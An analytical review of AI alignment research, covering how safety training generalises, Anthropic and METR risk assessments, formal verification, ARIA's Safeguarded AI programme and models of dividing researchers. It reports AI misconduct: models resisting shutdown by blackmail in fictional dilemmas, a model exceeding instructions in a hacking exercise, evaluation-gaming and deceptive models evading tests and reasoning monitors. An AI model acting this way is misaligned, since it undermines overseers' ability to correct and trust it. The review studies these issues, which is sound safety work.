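Nobody can yet test whether safety training transfers to superintelligence, but researchers can test whether it transfers across smaller changes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, in some cases blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, which was enough for chatbots but did not carry over to agents that use tools.

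Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Increasing this training set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) reduced the rate to about 1%.

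A different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In it, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the tests. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test had lowered the misbehaviour score on the test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. This is arguably worse than no training, because it hides the problem.

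With the model held fixed, nearly tripling the data reduced misbehaviour from 3% to 1%, so the method does scale with compute in the strict sense. But a better choice of what to teach achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how it should behave), misbehaviour went back up to 19%. The method therefore used compute to apply principles that people had written down. These results support Barak's call for repeated experiments but fit less well with a strong reading of the bitter lesson.

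Most of these experiments used small and mid-sized models. Anthropic applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which includes both a failure and a success, but it suggests that the successes are hard to repeat. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems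 without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning may thus become a weaker safety method as models improve, and the model-on-model monitoring that reassures Barak partly depends on it.

Behaviour outside the laboratory's own tests has been mixed too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, alignment training should work even when outer safeguards are missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security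 efforts* (2026) attributes this and some earlier incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it treats as alignment problems.

Anthropic nevertheless judged the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of that argument on experience with earlier models, and so assumes that this experience carries over to newer ones, which the pessimists doubt. The report lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Cotra also argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made models better aligned or just taught them to game the benchmarks.

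METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

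Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. This reason is the most important part of their review for Hoogland and Barak's case, because more compute will remove the protection that limited capabilities provide. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, no one has yet shown that compute-scalable methods can replace that protection.

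## What formal and verification approaches offer

If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, developers will need protection that also works for stronger models. A proof could provide it, as long as its assumptions are true. The best-known proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines the family by three parts that all the approaches share.

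### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs will affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. A proof about outputs alone is rarely enough. For example, proving that a household robot issues only permitted motor commands does not show that it will not injure anyone, because that also depends on where people are.

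Each part comes in weaker and stronger versions. A world model might be a learned simulator that nobody can read, a causal model that human experts have audited, or a model derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which requires a proof short enough for people to check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 includes proved upper limits on the probability of failure, so "guaranteed" need not mean zero risk.

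Verification can treat the AI as a black box. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a programme at the funder ARIA, describes a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. The AI proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes little compute, even though finding one can be very hard.

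### One case, from specification to proof

Electricity grids offer a practical example of such a proof. Operators need the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading anything. The exact calculation is slow, so engineers train neural networks to approximate it. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) set out to prove limits on how badly such a network could go wrong. One of their designs predicts voltages from the demand at every point in the grid, and standard equations then give the generator outputs and line currents. It ran about 6,800 to 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

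Here the world model is the equations and the electrical properties of the grid's lines. The specification is a set of limits on voltages, line currents and generator output. Giraud and colleagues wanted a result for every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. There are infinitely many such combinations, so testing could not cover them all.

Giraud and colleagues' verifier encloses the network's output between a lower and an upper function. If the upper function stays below a limit, so does the network. If the enclosure is too loose to settle this, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. For each limit, the researchers asked whether the network could ever exceed it by more than some amount. When the verifier proved that it could not, they tried a smaller amount. When it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a larger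 one. The smallest amount they proved is a ceiling on the worst violation.

On a grid with 57 connection points, the ceiling for line overloads was zero, so no combination of loads in the range makes the neural network predict a state that overloads a line. Most other ceilings were above zero. On the largest grid, with 793 points, the proof rules out only voltage violations above 35% of the nominal voltage, a ceiling that Giraud and colleagues accept may be too high for widespread use. The worst voltage violation in 5,000 test scenarios was 5%, so the true worst case lies between 5% and 35%.

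The proved limit on a network's violations can be far higher than the worst violation found in tests. For a version of the network trained without verification in mind, the proved limit on excess generator power was 3,820 units, while the worst excess in tests was 0.75. The high limit mostly reflects loose bounds. When the team added a penalty for worst-case violations during training, the limit fell to 4.66, and training took 42% longer. Engineers who want a useful proof therefore have to design the network for it.

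The proof covers a single moment on a grid whose lines match the model. It does not cover a fallen line, loads below 60%, or limits on how fast a generator can change its output. The predicted state could also meet every limit in the specification and still fail to deliver the right power to a particular town, because the predicted voltages imply a slightly different demand from the real one. In tests on the largest grid, the match at individual loads was only about 85%.

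Controlling a system over time takes another kind of proof. Engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the system a number. In the basic version, they choose thresholds γ ≤ δ < η and prove that

- B is at most γ in every starting state;
- B is at least η in every unsafe state;
- whenever B is at most δ, it is still at most δ one step later.

The system starts low and can never reach η, so it never becomes unsafe. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, trained neural networks to serve as B and certified a system of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Their method works only for systems in which raising one quantity never lowers another at the next step. Traffic networks often behave this way, but many systems do not.

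Direct proof may be infeasible for a neural network that controls a whole grid. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for ARIA's programme, therefore proposes having AI search for certificates like these and a small trusted program check them. People would then have to trust mainly the specification and the assumptions behind it.

### Weaker guarantees for larger systems

Two other lines of work accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for one that might apply to large language models.

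The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute works on asymptotic guarantees, which are arguments that a training method produces a safe system if training goes well enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched one for debate, using the example of an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. Their argument needs four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting it is used in can tolerate some errors. Theorists would supply the second claim, ideally by proving that an agent within some small margin of perfect play gives dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases.

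Such a theorem would let researchers check the easier question of whether training has converged, instead of testing whether the model is honest, which is very hard. But "mostly honest" is an average, so the guarantee suits research assistance better than tasks where one lie could be catastrophic. A model might also deliberately avoid trying certain strategies during training, which could make training look finished when it was not.

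The Alignment Research Center wants explanations of network behavior that are less strict than proofs. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians make educated guesses, treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose two safety filters each miss one dangerous input in 1,000. With no further information, the best guess is that both miss the same input one time in a million. If someone then notices that both always fail on a rare language that accounts for one in 2,000 dangerous inputs, the estimate rises to about one in 2,000.

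A heuristic explanation of a network would be a set of such connections in its weights that accounts for its behaviour. It could be used to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in any realistic number of tests. It could also help detect when the network behaves normally for an unfamiliar reason, as a deceptive model might. Unlike a proven upper bound, the estimate can be too low, because one missing connection can change it substantially.

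Early results are modest. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models with up to four layers. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity, the method closer to what the centre hopes for, beat plain random sampling but worked less well than searching for inputs that trigger the output.

### Agent foundations

Verifiers need a specification, and for some of the properties people most want in advanced AI, nobody knows how to write one. Agent foundations researchers work on that problem. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that is separate from its environment and has unlimited time to think. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, has limited computing power, and may build or become a more capable successor. Soares and Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a research agenda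 on what good reasoning would mean for such an agent.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), for example, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept being switched off. An agent that values its task more than being off has a reason to disable its shutdown button. If designers raise the value of being off, the agent may prefer to press the button itself. They can balance the two values so that the agent is indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals in the paper had all the properties the team wanted.

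*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its theorems are surprisingly strong, but the procedure is far too slow to use.

Results like these describe idealised agents, not a particular network, so they do not certify any system. They could instead help developers rule out designs that cannot work and decide what a specification should contain. Progress of this kind is hard to measure because there is no failure rate to track.

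### Why proofs should fail differently from tests

The main argument for all this work is that testing covers only a sample of cases, and the results apply to other cases only if they resemble the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone can also plant a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A self-driving car with a million accident-free test miles could still have accidents later if human drivers became more aggressive around it.

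A proof can cover all of a model's possible inputs rather than a sample, so it would hold even for a model that passes evaluations by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Proofs go wrong when an assumption is false or the specification leaves something out. Because these weaknesses differ from those of testing, a formal method might catch what an empirical one misses, which would make it valuable in a mixed portfolio even if it were weaker on its own. Both methods will still miss a hazard that nobody has thought of, because neither the tests nor the specification will include it.

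### Modelling the physical world

Critics mostly accept the argument about coverage but doubt that anyone can produce proofs that matter. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, stresses that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers verified properties of the Perseverance rover's software before it landed on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80%. Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, which was close to the limit at the time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

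Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and that researchers would do better to study the threats directly.

Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. To guarantee that a machine will not overheat, engineers need only a reliable claim that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. They do not need to know the exact temperature or have complete data about the starting conditions. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell and rejecting every sequence that might. This caution would also block some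 useful gene therapies.

This answers the demand for exactness and fits the power grid well, but it does not fully address the point about unknowns. A cautious model has to include every route to harm, and a cell-entry check would miss one that Dickson had already mentioned, inserting a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. Biologists have to judge whether the list of routes is complete, because a proof cannot establish that.

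Model error also adds up over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues reason, then a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is 0.1%, the chance of no failure is about 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Estimating ε for a physical system also requires measurement, so the final guarantee is partly empirical. This weakens the claim that its errors are separate from those of testing.

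Ammann's remedy is to prove less at a time and monitor the system as it runs. In one design, a capable AI controls the system while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. The verifier has to show only that, over the next step or two, the system will stay in a state from which the trusted controller can recover. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands over control if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds answered that monitoring is a good idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This seems too harsh, because a guarantee depends on assumptions that monitoring can check. Engineers inspect bridges even after calculating the load they can bear, because the calculation assumes sound steel.

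Dickson also worries that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, but people would then have to trust the hardware too.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Dickson argues that no specification could rule out misinformation, because whether a chatbot's answer does harm depends on what people later do with it. Even an authentic photograph can mislead if someone presents it out of context. A commenter in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* shows that specifications can be hard to write even when human behavior isn't involved. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because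 the specification would need to describe every system the program might reach.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of checking a system's meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases, which makes it less important than it may seem. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro points out in the same discussion that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software and can design systems that are easy to verify.

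Ammann mostly replies by narrowing the claim. Guaranteed Safe AI would require specifying which states a particular system must avoid, not defining harm or human preferences in general. Ammann considers it well suited to electrical grids and supply chains but poorly suited to chatbots, because natural language is too open. Omohundro narrows the DNA proposal in a similar way. Biosafety experts would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that a synthesis machine makes nothing else, so nobody would have to prove which sequences are harmless.

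These are sensible moves, but they concede Dickson's point about the systems that AI companies mainly sell. Hatfield-Dodds complains, largely fairly, that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that their approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees could together limit the damage done by an AI that escaped control, because the power grid and laboratories would be harder to attack. That may well be true, but limiting the damage would not make the AI any better aligned.

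### Proofs about large networks

Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would also make the conclusions irrelevant. The grid results support the objection about size. The network for the largest grid had just three hidden layers of 250 neurons, and the verifier still ran out of time before it could tighten some of the bounds.

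Ammann largely agrees and says that Guaranteed Safe AI does not need proofs about large models. A gatekeeper checks what the model produces, such as a program or a schedule, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what its speaker calls a toy example, a small network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned the network into code, and a proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

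The reply works when a task has a product that can be checked, but a clever AI might hide something harmful in a product that meets its specification. Ammann would address this by requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI no choice except whether to answer. Few tasks have only one correct solution, but Ammann would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has.

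Hatfield-Dodds doubts that AI restricted in this way could compete with less restricted systems, and notes that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Ammann's response does not remove that problem. A gatekeeper protects only the people who use one, so its effect on overall risk depends on whether companies and governments would insist on it.

### A decade of theory

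The last objection is that MIRI focused on technical research from about 2013, and more than ten years later no AI company builds its systems around the results. In 2017 MIRI began a mostly unpublished programme to find an alternative to ordinary machine learning that would be easier to understand and align, and in 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. In early 2024 it said that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time. It prioritised policy and public communication, aiming for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and parted ways with its agent foundations team.

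The record is a good reason to doubt that agent foundations will pay off within a few years. It gives much less support to the rest of the field, since MIRI left because it thought no technical approach was moving fast enough, not to pursue a more promising one.

The effort was also small. Ten people working for ten years would amount to 100 person-years, or about two months of work for the 604 people on the 2025 list of safety organisations. Theories of this kind can take decades, so the lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence of what a larger effort would find. It is more worrying that people outside the subject have been able to use so few of its partial results. A funder could reasonably want to see a usable partial result before paying for a much larger programme.

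Formal verification has a better record. Ammann's plan for ARIA cites an American defence programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even when it was running on a piloted helicopter. The main obstacle to verification was the effort of writing proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the system. That obstacle is now shrinking as AI systems learn to write the proofs. This weakens the case against verification more than the case against agent foundations, where the hard part is knowing what to prove.

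## What machine-written proofs change

Formal verification used to be a clear example of safety work that did not scale with compute, because specialists wrote the proofs by hand and more computing power did little to speed them up. AI systems now write many of the proofs, so developers can use compute to produce guarantees, and the distinction between methods that scale with compute and those that don't is less clear.

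A model writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq checks each step. If a step fails, the model receives the error and tries again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a hallucinated step does no harm if the checker rejects it. More compute allows more attempts, and many agents can work on different parts of a large proof at once.

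Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude turned a proof that originally ran to 129 pages into 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year community effort to do the same. Anthropic reports that Claude's agents produced about six billion tokens of output and ran on a general-purpose model. Lines of proof are a poor measure of progress, since a machine may write a long proof where a person would find a short one. The project also does not show how far the same model would have got with half the compute. Even so, a laboratory can now produce more proofs by running more agents.

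### ARIA's change of plan

The British funder ARIA had to decide what this meant for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, the main public investment in the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call Guaranteed Safe AI. The original plan, from early 2024, had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper that checks proofs.

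For the machine-learning part of the programme, ARIA would have given £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit, whose researchers would have trained AI systems to use the programme's tools. In the first phase, ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable than at the start, because many of the skills it would develop would probably "come online soon by default". Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested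 stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA cut one investment in formal methods because it expected compute-driven progress elsewhere to supply the same thing. It still valued proofs, since Ammann reports that the £18 million moved to the tools. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that safety researchers should leave alone the problems that scaling will solve anyway.

The bet looks good so far. Within a year, general-purpose models from commercial laboratories were writing proofs on a scale that a non-profit with £18 million would have struggled to match. But ARIA had also required the non-profit to have strong governance and security, which general progress in AI does not provide. The programme's tools now depend on models that a few companies control.

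The changes to the applications matter more for alignment. ARIA dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. The second programme thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also now rejects its earlier assumption that developers might keep dangerous dual-use AI off the open market. The programme therefore aims mostly to make society harder to attack, which is worthwhile but different from making powerful AI safe. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

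The plans for the toolkit are still broad. Mathematicians are working on a common language for describing software, physical processes and neural networks, so that people can combine models of each. Engineers are building a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs in parallel. Other teams study how people can write and audit specifications, and whose preferences should decide how much risk is acceptable. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

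Under Ammann, it also takes proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and an outside partner attacks each finished system. Dalrymple suggested one possible target, a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train models on it. As a training signal, proofs would be harder for models to game than tests. If companies do this, each new generation of models will make the tools more useful. The training may also make the models more capable in general, which people worried about a takeover might see as a drawback.

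### Proofs for 123 libraries

The clearest test of ARIA's expectation about general models came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs.

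*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how researchers turned existing tests into theorems. A fuzz test can show that a program did not crash on the inputs tried, while the corresponding theorem states that it will not crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Smith reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, which Rocq checked. Some programs did crash, and Claude had to fix the bugs before it could prove the theorems. A few of those bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

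EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of Claude's proofs. The proofs cover 239 test programs, not every way of using the libraries. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code), but a function that returns the wrong answer without triggering any of these could still pass. They also assume a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, running one thread at a time under a mathematical model of Linux.

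Few laptops or servers match that description. Most use x86 processors, which are notably harder to model, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team has published a proof for a complete x86 program, which it produced using frontier models with guidance from human experts. Both projects work on compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. However, a proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not carry over to the x86 version.

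The usual benchmark for the effort such work takes is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic and Theorem finished their work on 123 libraries in a few weeks. Even if all 15 authors had spent a whole month on nothing else, that would be about one and a quarter person-years, not counting earlier work on the tools. But this comparison favors the newer project, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than proving that it never crashes. It is safer to conclude that modest properties now take little enough effort that researchers can prove them by the hundred.

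Stronger properties are also becoming easier to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified the library behind the messaging app Signal at the level of machine code. Among other things, it proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read old messages. The prover agents worked without human help and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

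### What is still expensive

The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that specify what security means and describe how the processor behaves. No checker can confirm that these lines are correct. They are only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but an error in them could make the proofs worthless. Chaudhuri and colleagues had autonomous agents write the proofs but had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications.

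Even a two-line specification can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because no proof could succeed. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because a prover may find a valid proof of something nobody needed.

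OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows why people still have to check that the code accompanying a paper states the right theorem. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

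Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the theorem's statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Anthropic avoided this problem with Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean's main library already contained a trusted statement to compare with. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts welcome AI provers but fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

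Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in software verification has likewise moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the evidence from mathematics is consistent with their claim.

A world model is still hard to build even when it only has to describe a computer, which people designed to follow written rules. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified compression program with random inputs and found a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. The flaw was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, which the proof did not cover. Verifiers can certainly overlook part of a power grid or a cell in the same way.

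Large neural networks are a third area where proofs still take a lot of resources. Anthropic's FlashProve lets a customer verify which model answered a prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model. The customer learns that the right network produced the answer, but not whether the answer is honest or the network is safe.

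None of the results in this section shows that a model's goals are safe. Claude's proofs about a compression library would be just as valid if Claude wanted to deceive its developers, so people can rely on the proofs, but the proofs are not evidence about Claude's goals. Provers cannot help with a property such as honesty until somebody writes a specification for it.

### The value of one more formal researcher

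Machine-written proofs could make people who write specifications much more productive. Suppose a researcher needs three months to write a good specification, and proving that a program meets it takes another five person-years. The proof is then 95% of the work. If machines take it over, one researcher can produce four verified programs a year instead of one every five years or so. A funder who found formal work too slow in 2024 should reconsider it.

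AI provers might also help theorists. The UK AI Security Institute's plan for debate needs a theorem that good debaters are mostly honest. A theorist could use a prover to try many versions of the theorem's assumptions and quickly drop those that fail. Agent foundations researchers could do the same with definitions of agency, but they would still have to judge which definitions are worth trying.

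The opposing argument starts from ARIA's own reasoning. If general models learned to write proofs without a dedicated programme, they may learn to write specifications too, and a researcher who starts training now could find that models already do the work by the time they finish. Anthropic and Theorem already took their specifications from existing tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* goes further by using one general specification of correctness for a whole class of tasks. In translating proofs from Rocq to Lean, this approach was 350 times faster than manual verification, and the human effort stays constant however many files are translated.

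Commercial interest also lowers the value of a charitable grant. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that the number of verification start-ups has soared and that software engineers now ask what they can prove about a system rather than how to prove it. Companies have good reasons to pay for secure software, so one more researcher may add little, and that work may have little to do with alignment.

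Which argument is right depends largely on whether specifications can become easy to produce in the way proofs did. Proofs became easy to produce because a checker could reject bad ones automatically, which let models improve by trial and error. No such checker exists for whether a specification matches what people want. Partial substitutes include testing a specification on known examples and proving that it has the consequences everyone expects. Translation suits Theorem's method because the output must mean the same as the input, which makes a general specification easy to write. A safe goal for a powerful agent is harder to specify because there is no original to compare it with.

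An additional proof engineer is therefore probably less valuable than before, and someone who can specify a safety property of advanced AI is probably more valuable, at least for the next few years. Grouping both as "formal researchers" hides this difference. People who can write such specifications are also much rarer, and it is not clear that more funding can produce many of them quickly.

Formal work also depends more on the rest of the field now. When an AI system helps to write a specification, a subtle omission can get past the checker, so people have to trust the system more than they would if it only wrote proofs. Ammann's list of open questions for the programme includes how well alignment methods will keep working as capabilities grow, and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The researchers best placed to answer these questions are mostly those who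 train and test large models.

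## Dividing researchers between rival approaches

The value of one more researcher on an agenda depends partly on how many people already work on it. Since 1990, philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of how a research community divides its people among rival approaches, which they call the division of cognitive labour. Nobody can put real numbers for alignment into these models yet, but they are still useful for working out which numbers would settle an argument about concentration.

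### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess and build toy models. Everybody agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building could have worked, so the chemists have still not found the structure. Each of them made a sensible choice, but a planner in charge of them all would have had a few build models.

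Kitcher gives each method what later writers call a success function, p(n), which is the probability that the method delivers the answer if n people work on it. It is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling, the chance the method would have with unlimited staff. If at most one of two methods can work, a community of N people with a of them on method A succeeds with probability

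pA(a) + pB(N − a)

The planner should compare the methods' marginal returns. If a person would add more to B than A would lose, the planner should move that person to B, and keep moving people until the two returns are equal or everyone works on one method. The next researcher could easily add more to the worse method, because the better one may already have nearly all the people it can use.

In Kitcher's simplest case, a method with n researchers has a chance of success p(n) = c(1 − exp(−kn)), where c is the ceiling and k is how quickly the method responds to extra people. If k is the same for methods A and B, dividing N researchers between them is best whenever ln(cA/cB) is less than kN. With ceilings of 50% for A and 20% for B and a k of 0.01, a field should put everyone on A until it has about 92 researchers, and divide them once it is larger.

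A researcher can work on one approach while believing that a rival is the better bet. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Even if du Toit was unreasonable, geology was better off because somebody was working on the theory. An alignment researcher could likewise choose an agenda with a 5% chance of success because the field is better off if someone works on it.

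### A field of 600 researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. A field has 600 researchers and two approaches, of which at most one can succeed. With a people on A and b on B, the chances are

pA(a) = 0.5(1 − exp(−a/100))

pB(b) = 0.2(1 − exp(−b/20))

Approach A has a ceiling of 50% and a constant of 100, and B has a ceiling of 20% and a constant of 20. An approach gets about 95% of the way to its ceiling when the number of people working on it is three times its constant, which is 300 people for A and 60 for B.

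Suppose that 588 people work on A and 12 on B, roughly the 2% that theory and guarantees have on the 2025 list of organisations. The field's chance of success is 58.9%. One more person would add 0.0014 percentage points on A and 0.55 on B, almost 400 times as much. The best split makes the marginal returns equal:

0.005 exp(−a/100) = 0.01 exp(−b/20)

Since a + b = 600, this gives b = (6 + ln 2)/0.06, or about 112. Moving 100 people from A to B raises the chance of success from 58.9% to 69.5%. A loses only a quarter of a percentage point, because it already had so many people that the last 100 added little.

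If B responds slowly, with a constant of 2,000 instead of 20, the best number of researchers on B rises to about 199. The shortage of researchers on B is then larger than before, but eliminating it raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, from 50% to 51%.

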